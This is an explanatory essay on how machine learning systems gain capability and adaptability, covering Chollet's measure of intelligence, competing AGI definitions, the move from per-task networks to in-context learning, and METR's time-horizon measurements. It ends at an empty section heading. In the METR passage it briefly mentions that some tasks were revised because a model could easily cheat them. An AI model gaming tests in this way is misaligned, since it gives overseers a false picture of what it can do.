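# How fast machine learning is improving, how well systems adapt to new tasks, and what this implies for when AI becomes broadly competent

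## What is the difference between a more capable system and a more adaptable one?

Machine learning systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, derive their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A system becomes more capable when it does more tasks or does them better, and more adaptable when it needs less preparation for a new task. Capability and adaptability often rise together, but one can rise without the other. Forecasts of when AI will match skilled people across most intellectual work depend on how the two are related.

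### How developers build a model

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. The model guesses the output for an example, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Researchers call this process, repeated over an enormous number of examples, deep learning. Some developers keep the weights secret, while others publish them for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls a model with published weights an open-weight model.

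For a language model, the first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train on a large part of everything people have written. The resulting model has wide knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task. Fine-tuning then changes the weights further to suit a narrower purpose, for instance by training the model on thousands of completed tax returns.

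In-context learning lets a model perform a task using instructions, a few worked examples or a whole manual that a user puts in the input, without changing the model's weights. The model loses the skill once that material is removed. Continual learning, in which a system retains what it learns after deployment and builds on it, is a separate and harder problem.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes successful ones more likely. The method is easiest to apply to verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result quickly, such as sums with known answers or programs that must pass tests. Developers have used it to produce reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and can use more computation on harder problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*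 (2026), gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from size alone.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The harness is the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and may do. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest of it. They concede that the same model then looks more intelligent with a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

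Most such tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They are easy to repeat and the same for everyone, so they are useful for comparing systems. A high score can mean different things depending on how the system achieved it.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Two systems can score the same on a benchmark but differ in how well they adapt. Suppose that each answers 90 of 100 questions on income tax correctly. Developers fine-tuned the first on several hundred thousand solved questions under the current tax code, while the second had no special preparation and works from the text of the law. If the legislature then rewrites the rules on capital gains, the first system will keep applying the old rules until someone assembles a new set of solved questions and retrains it. Given the new text and a few examples, the second will soon answer about as well as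 before.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) builds a theory on this difference. Its author, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers can produce skill at any known task, either by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. His extreme example is a program that stores every situation it has seen with the right response and, for a new situation, returns the response to the nearest match. With enough data, such a program could master any video game while having almost no ability to generalise.

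OpenAI Five trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players at a version of the video game Dota 2 limited to 16 of its more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

Skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans, so people are easily misled when they judge machines the same way. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn much else. A chess program, however, may play well using methods that work only for chess. In Chollet's account, the intelligence behind such a program belongs to the engineers who wrote it.

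Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation covers new cases of a familiar kind, such as a new taxpayer whose affairs fall under rules the system knows. Broad generalisation covers a whole field, including situations the system's developers did not foresee, such as a reformed tax code. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new kinds of task that share only abstract features with earlier ones, as when a tax adviser retrains as a nurse. He placed the machine learning of 2019 at the local level.

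A task may be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who may have prepared the system for it. Chollet therefore wanted tests whose tasks neither the system nor its developers had seen.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains, over some range of tasks, for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, with more credit where the task requires more generalisation. His formula measures all of these as information. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest computer program, S, that performs a task well enough. Three quantities follow:

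- Priors, P, are the share of S that the system already contains before it starts to learn the task.
- Experience, E, is the relevant and new information that the system receives while learning, added up step by step and divided by H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty, G, is the share of S still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. If the simplest rule that fits the examples also passes the test, G is zero.

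Leaving aside how likely each course of training is, a task then contributes

value × skill × G ÷ (P + E)

to the system's intelligence, and the total is an average over all tasks in the chosen range. "Value" is a weight that the person doing the measuring chooses.

As an invented example, let G be 0.5 for the new tax code, and let both systems start with P at 0.2. The flexible system reaches the required skill with E at 0.3, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The drilled system has to see the same kinds of case many times before it learns them, so its E is 1.8 and its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8), or 0.25. Both systems end up equally good at tax, but the flexible one learned four times as efficiently.

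Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. In practice, the formula is useful as a guide to designing tests that compare results while holding prior knowledge and practice roughly equal. Chollet offered it as a useful tool and made no claim to a "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

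The formula also has a drawback for forecasting, because it counts prior knowledge against a system. A language model whose pretraining covered most of what people have published on tax may learn a reform in minutes, but the formula would give it little credit because it started so close to the goal. That is reasonable in a theory of intelligence. An employer, though, cares what the next task will cost with the system as it is now, including the computing bill, which Chollet's main formula leaves out. For forecasting, adaptability can therefore be defined more simply as how well and how cheaply a system learns a task it was not prepared for, whatever gave it a head start.

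### What counts as broad competence

Broad competence is the ability to do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about the threshold and about whether the system has to learn. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) divides the definitions into those about AI that can do tasks and those about AI that can learn to do them.

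Burnell and colleagues recount that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 2001 for a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The book's description of AGI already included learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created.

OpenAI's 2018 charter has no such requirement. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

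The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, used a more exact threshold in its spring 2026 round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must be commercially available and do these tasks at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The threshold does not depend on how the system acquired its abilities.

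*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a mixed approach. It compares a system with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, each worth 10% of the score. One of the ten is storing new information in long-term memory, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored zero in 2025, against a total of 57%. A system that retained nothing new could therefore score as high as 90%, but AGI requires 100%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, relies entirely on learning. It requires a system to be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

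| Definition | What the system must achieve | Must it learn new tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | In part |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do | Yes |

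Definitions based on performance let one list tasks and check whether a system can do them. But *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that a very large collection of narrow skills can come close to satisfying such a definition without being what the definition was meant to describe. Goldfeder and colleagues add that the list of tasks never ends, and they would measure the speed of learning instead. However, they limit their standard to tasks with "utility" and don't define that word, so someone still has to choose the tasks.

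In practice, capability and adaptability are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Professional work requires a good deal of learning; the tax adviser, for example, has to learn new rules after every reform. A system that could not learn would fail some of the tasks on LEAP's list unless its developers kept retraining it.

### From adaptability to dates

Adaptability affects when AI becomes broadly competent because it changes how much work AI companies must do for each new task. Suppose that intellectual work consists of 1,000 kinds of task, and that AI companies can collect data and train systems for 50 more of them each year. Covering all of them would take 20 years, or ten if the companies doubled their pace. Suppose instead that a system can learn any of the 1,000 from a manual and a few days of correction. Accountancy firms, hospitals and ministries could then all teach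 their own copies at the same time, without waiting for AI companies to prepare the system for each task. The remaining limits would be computing power and the speed at which organisations change.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that AI will become broadly competent gradually, one field at a time. According to the paper, reasoning models can automate a field if pretraining covered the field's knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Gathering the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, so companies will start where the returns are highest. The paper dates from April 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median human player (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

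The argument is weaker than it looks in both directions. First, adding skills one at a time need not be slow. Skills overlap, so the five-hundredth may take far less work to add than the fifth. Companies can also automate the preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* itself describes a loop in which a model invents practice tasks, solves them and then trains on the solutions that a checker accepts, up to millions of tasks. A model could gain a broad range of skills quickly this way even if it remained a poor learner. Second, learning efficiently doesn't guarantee a high standard. Chollet distinguished efficiency from what he called potential, the best performance a system can ever reach on a task. A system that learned tax law in an afternoon but never got beyond the level of a junior clerk would fall short of LEAP's threshold.

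The route also determines how much the choice of definition matters. If companies add the 1,000 kinds of task at 50 a year, and all are equally valuable, AI passes the "most" threshold in OpenAI's definition after about ten years. LEAP's threshold covers every occupation, so AI wouldn't meet it until the slowest one was covered, perhaps close to the twentieth year. If a system could learn any job cheaply and well, it would meet the two definitions at close to the same time.

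## How did systems go from learning one task each to handling many?

In the early 2010s, developers usually trained a separate neural network for each task. By 2020, a user could give a language model a new task by typing a few examples. Adaptation became easy because developers moved most of the learning into one large training stage that all later tasks share. The cost of that stage rose steeply.

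### One network per game

In 2013 DeepMind, then a London start-up, built an agent that learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. The network took in the last four frames and estimated, for each joystick action, the points that would follow. The agent usually chose the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acted at random to explore. Training moved each estimate towards

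points just scored + γ × best estimate for the next screen,

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later points count for less. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same design and settings for seven games and beat a human expert at three. Two years later the agent reached more than 75% of a professional's level in over half of 49 games, as Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported.

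The design was general, but each trained network played only one game. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) points out that DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game on about 924 hours of play, while the professional had practised each game for about two hours. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, the agent scored below 10% of the human level. Two of the paper's authors matched the professional within 20 minutes, after watching two minutes of expert play. The paper adds that the network would perform badly if the game's colours or goal changed, unless someone retrained it.

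Later versions came much closer to the professional's score at Frostbite, and one reached 96% of it. By 2020 a system had succeeded at 57 games using a controller that managed its learning in each, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

### Reusing a trained network

Image recognition networks could be reused for new tasks with less training. A network that can tell 1,000 kinds of object apart has learned to detect edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for other tasks too. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, took a network trained on 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs and kept its weights fixed. They ran new pictures through it, took 4,096 numbers from a late layer, and trained only a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers.

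Training a classifier to distinguish 200 bird species took 5,994 labelled photographs, or about 30 per species. The classifier got 61.8% right with the help of cropped and rotated copies of the pictures. The best method in the comparison that did not use such a network got 56.8%, and it also needed people to mark the birds' body parts.

Language systems followed a few years later. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, pretrained a network to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it to judge whether film reviews were favourable. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When they also gave it 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews. Fine-tuning too aggressively could erase what the network had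 learned in pretraining, so they adjusted the last layer first and then gradually included the earlier ones.

Google's *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) made this the standard method. The researchers pretrained a network on 3.3 billion words, mainly by hiding some of them and having it fill the gaps. For each new task, they added one output layer and fine-tuned all the weights, which took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google machine for AI computing. The tasks in their main benchmark had between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled examples. On the smallest, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 70.1%, against 56.0% for OpenAI's first GPT model. But people still had to label the data, and each task needed its own copy of the model.

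### From labelled data to plain requests

OpenAI trained GPT-2 without labelled data. A system built for one task estimates the probability of an output given an input, P(output | input). A general system has to estimate P(output | input, task), and Radford, Wu and colleagues observed in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that the task can itself be written as text. For example, a web page that quotes a French sentence and then translates it contains an example of the translation task. They trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages and tested it on tasks without fine-tuning it for them.

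GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, where the score measures overlap with the correct answers. It matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using CoQA's 127,000 training examples. However, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that results on such tasks were far from the best available.

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with a written instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the input, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA it scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so most of the gain over GPT-2 came without any examples. Examples mattered more on TriviaQA, a quiz, where they raised accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%, level with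 the best fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

GPT-3 was hard to instruct because it had learned to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper does. Instruction training addressed this by fine-tuning models on many kinds of request paired with good responses. In 2021 Google trained a model called FLAN on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, and tested it on kinds of task left out of this training. When neither model was given examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) also learned from people's rankings of its answers, and raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3. Developers did this training once, and afterwards users could often just say what they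 wanted.

### Agents for many tasks

DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single set of network weights to play games, hold conversations, caption images and control a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on recorded examples of all 604 tasks it covered. Gato therefore handled a much wider range of tasks than the Atari agent, but it wasn't much better at learning new ones.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), by contrast, worked only in a simulated 3D world of simple objects, but the rules changed from task to task and were often hidden. For instance, touching a yellow sphere to a black cube might turn both into something else. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how DeepMind trained AdA on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with up to six trials at each. The world reset after every trial, but the agent's memory did not, so it could do better by experimenting in early trials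 and using what it learned in later ones.

DeepMind then froze the weights and tested AdA on new tasks. Its score rose with more trials on over 80% of these tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players, although the humans complained of lag. AdA failed a task that required using one object to move another, which was extremely rare in training. Its quick learning also depended on 100 billion training steps, which would be more than a century of play even if each step were a single frame.

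Tool-using agents combine language models with this kind of trial and feedback. The harness puts a written description of each tool into the model's input. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the input for the next step. ReAct, a 2022 method of this kind, needed only one or two worked examples to beat specially trained systems at simulated household tasks and online shopping. To add a tool, a developer writes a description and grants access. Being able to use new tools this way doesn't show whether an agent gets better over the course of a long job.

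| System | What a new task required | Did the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Atari agent | A fresh network and about 924 hours of play | Yes, all of them |
| Reused image network | Thousands of labelled pictures | Only in a small added classifier |
| BERT | 2,500 to 392,000 labelled examples | Yes, in a separate copy |
| GPT-3 | An instruction and up to about 100 examples | No |
| Instruction-trained model | Often only an instruction | No |
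| AdA | A few trials of 10 to 40 seconds | No |
| Tool-using agent | A goal, tool descriptions and access | No |

### In-context learning step by step

Suppose a shop wants to sort its messages from customers under two made-up labels, and an employee types:

- The parcel arrived crushed → plim
- Lovely colours, thank you → dorv
- I have waited three weeks → plim
- It fits perfectly →

A good language model will continue with "dorv". In simplified form, this happens as follows:

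1. Software splits the text into fragments, called tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. The crushed parcel and the three-week wait end up with similar numbers, because pretraining has shaped the network to represent complaints alike.
3. At the last arrow, the network combines the kind of message that came just before with the label that followed earlier messages of that kind.
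4. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and "dorv" gets the highest.

No weight changes at any point.

### Why in-context learning arises

Nobody programmed this ability into GPT-3, and there are two main accounts of where it comes from. Brown and colleagues describe it as meta-learning, or learning to learn. Web pages are full of series of similar items, such as vocabulary lists and worked sums. A network that picks up the pattern from the first few items will predict the rest better, so pretraining strengthens the weights that let it do so. Over many documents, the network acquires a general procedure for learning from the text it is given.

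AdA supports this account, since practice at adapting produced an agent that adapts, and training on a pool of 25 billion tasks worked better than training on one of 200 million. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews work on possible mechanisms. Researchers have found "induction heads", parts of the attention mechanism that copy from earlier in the input. They have also shown that networks with attention can imitate gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, while processing an input, but this doesn't show that language models work this way in practice.

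In the second account, implicit inference, pretraining has already taught the model the task and the examples only identify it:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | prompt, task) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose a prompt could call for sorting messages by mood or by topic, and the model starts with odds of 1 to 9 for mood. If each example in the prompt is three times as likely under mood as under topic, three examples multiply the odds by 27, making them 27 to 9. The examples raise the probability of mood from 10% to 75% without teaching the model anything new about moods.

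Xie and colleagues (2021) produced in-context learning in small networks by pretraining them on artificial documents, each with a hidden theme that the network had to infer. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported more direct evidence from real language models in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones, and the performance of 12 models, including GPT-3, barely fell. If the models had been learning the task from the labels, their performance should have fallen a lot.

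The two accounts are compatible, and how much each explains probably depends on the task. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 must have learned translation in pretraining but probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt. In the shop example, the model can already distinguish complaints from compliments and gets only the labels from the prompt. The difference matters because a model that could only choose among tasks it had already learned would fail at a truly new one.

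Size also matters, though there may be no sharp threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability first emerged at around 100 billion weights and that better methods have since lowered the figure. But Brown and colleagues saw fairly smooth gains from 125 million weights upwards, and AdA had the ability with 353 million because DeepMind had trained it specifically to adapt.

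More examples in a model's input do not always help. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. Two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion weights stopped improving long before their inputs were full, and later made more errors. Both are small by current standards, so leading models may benefit from more examples. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that a model may encode new meanings from its input and still be unable to use them flexibly. Reasoning models seem to overcome part of this problem, but the paper could not explain how. Statisticians also still find in-context learning "poorly understood", according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026).

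### The price of cheap adaptation

Brown and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second. Once trained, GPT-3 could write 100 pages using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents.

Pretraining a shared model saves money only if the model is used for enough tasks. For example, if pretraining cost $100 million, each new task then cost $100, and a separate system for each task cost $50,000, the shared model would save $49,900 per task and break even after about 2,004 tasks. A developer with millions of customers would pass that point quickly, but a hospital with three tasks would have no financial reason to pretrain its own model.

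In-context learning also has a running cost. A user who puts a 300-page manual in the input pays for the model to process it, and pays again in later sessions unless the provider stores the intermediate results. Fine-tuning costs more at the start, but the model no longer needs the manual afterwards, so it may be cheaper for a job that comes up a million times.

If a task is very different from anything in pretraining, adapting the model takes more work, and the developer may have to collect data and train again.

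### Is it fair to compare models with children?

Children hear roughly 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while many current models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). That is 10,000 to 1 million times as many. This ratio compares unlike things, though people often cite it as proof that machines learn inefficiently.

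Leading models learn to do more than young children. A three-year-old can hold a conversation, while a leading model also covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages. Howard and Ruder trained their network on 103 million words, close to the 100 million that *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) uses to represent language experience up to early adolescence. That was enough for the network to learn text classification quickly, but not nearly enough to give it GPT-3's abilities.

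A word count also leaves out most of a child's experience. Children see and handle the things people talk about, and they get answers when they speak. They also inherit a brain shaped by evolution. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* concludes that people never start from scratch and that this is the secret of their success.

A better test is to give a model about as many words as a child hears, and preferably the same kind of words. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded around children aged 6 to 36 months. With more text, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they gained less in meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. We would expect this if children learn much about meaning and the world from sight and touch.

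In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) fitted a growth curve to parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to age^κ. If κ is 1, each hour of listening counts equally, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. The estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. Frank then trained GPT-2-type models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ stayed around 1.

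This is stronger evidence of a real difference than the raw ratio is, because the models were trained on about as much data as a child gets. Part of the children's acceleration may still come from growing memory and better control of speech, since the reports count the words children say. Frank's evidence is also statistical and doesn't establish the cause.

Even "child-sized" is hard to define. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant* (2026) found little agreement on what a realistic collection of text should contain. Researchers also usually train a model on the same text three to ten times, so a model given 100 million words may process a billion.

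Children therefore probably learn language from less data than models do, but by a smaller factor than the headline ratio suggests. For forecasts, an educated adult is a closer parallel to a pretrained model, since both bring years' worth of preparation to a new job. The gap in data matters most where there is little text to train on, as with a firm's unwritten procedures or a new field.

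## How is progress measured when each test is soon beaten, and how fast is it?

Once models could attempt almost any task from a plain request, researchers could compare them on hundreds of shared tests. Many of those tests stopped being useful within a few years because the best models all scored near the top. Two measures have lasted longer. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Epoch AI, another research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

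### Why single benchmarks wear out

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law, is a typical example of a test that was soon beaten. In 2020 the best language model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) reports scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. As scores neared that limit, which researchers call saturation, the gaps between leading models became small enough to be chance, and companies stopped reporting the score.

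Harder tests have not lasted much longer. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix faults in real software, the best result rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Researchers designed Humanity's Last Exam to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts. The top score was 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025, and Lee found that it had risen to 44.7% by April 2026.

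Percentages also distort the pace of progress before a test saturates. If a model's odds of answering a typical question correctly rise 7.4-fold every year, its score will go from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and then 98%. This steady improvement looks like a slow start, a sudden leap and a plateau on a chart. Researchers can't simply join the scores from one benchmark to those from the next, either. Humanity's Last Exam is harder than MMLU, but the two sets of scores don't measure how much harder.

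### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's solution was to use tasks that range from very easy to very hard and measure them all by how long a person needs to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

The first collection, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language. Another 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven were AI research problems that take eight hours or more. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips without losing any of its functions. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

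METR measures human times by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average and asking them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which suits a scale built on ratios. If one person needs one hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

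METR then puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. With h for the model's 50% horizon and t for the human time, the curve that METR fits to the results can be written as

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

where the odds are the number of successes per failure and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve, because the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises.

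If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, then h ÷ t at 1.5 hours is 12 ÷ 1.5, or 8. An 80% success rate is odds of 4 to 1, so 8^b = 4 and b is 2/3. Each halving of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. The curve predicts that the model will succeed on 72% of three-hour tasks, 61% of six-hour tasks and 39% of 24-hour tasks.

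The same curve puts the 99% horizon at 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could swing the result. Real curves can be even flatter. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

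The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work on its own, as people often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's example is GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A set of 1,000 one-hour maths problems still counts as one-hour tasks, not one long task, because 1,000 people could share them out.

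### From minutes to a day or more

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its measurements. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. This brought the total to 228 tasks. METR then remeasured 14 models. The results for five of them, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets, show both the growth and the uncertainty.

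| Model | First version, 170 tasks (minutes) | Version 1.1, 228 tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] |
| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] |

The new tasks gave lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models, so the estimated growth since 2023 became faster. The long-run growth estimate barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models before GPT-4.

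| Period | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days [162–223] | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days [129–211] | 131 days [107–161] |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Small differences in doubling time make a large difference to yearly growth. Horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold in a year. Those that double every 131 days grow about sevenfold, and those that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold.

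Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

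METR's update of 20 November 2026 extended its test with new, harder tasks that have checkable answers. On these tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The human times for the new tasks are less certain than those for short ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones, so the 27-hour figure is probably based in part on judgement rather than measured times.

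The 27-hour figure is also lower than the earlier series would predict. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, they would have reached nearly 70 hours by November. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the same growth gives about 30. The February estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for models than old tasks of the same length. The doubling time is a safer guide than the horizon of any one model.

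### Few long tasks and few human testers

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves to estimate the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left little to set an upper bound on the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the result from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

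More long tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

The timings of shorter tasks have problems too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR had 286 successful human attempts for 97 of its original tasks, or about three per task, and found the testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts. Witkin also objects to paying testers by the hour, since slow workers earn more. METR countered this incentive with bonuses for finishing successfully and for beating other testers' times, but it is unknown whether the two effects cancelled out.

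Errors like these matter much more for the horizons than for the rate of growth. If every human time were double its true value, every model's horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

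METR also leaves out attempts in which people failed. Someone who gives up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so this makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

METR's estimate of the growth rate could be too low if it gave the harder tasks to stronger testers. Its times for those tasks would then be too short, which would make the horizons of recent models too low compared with those of older ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

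### Does human time measure difficulty for a machine?

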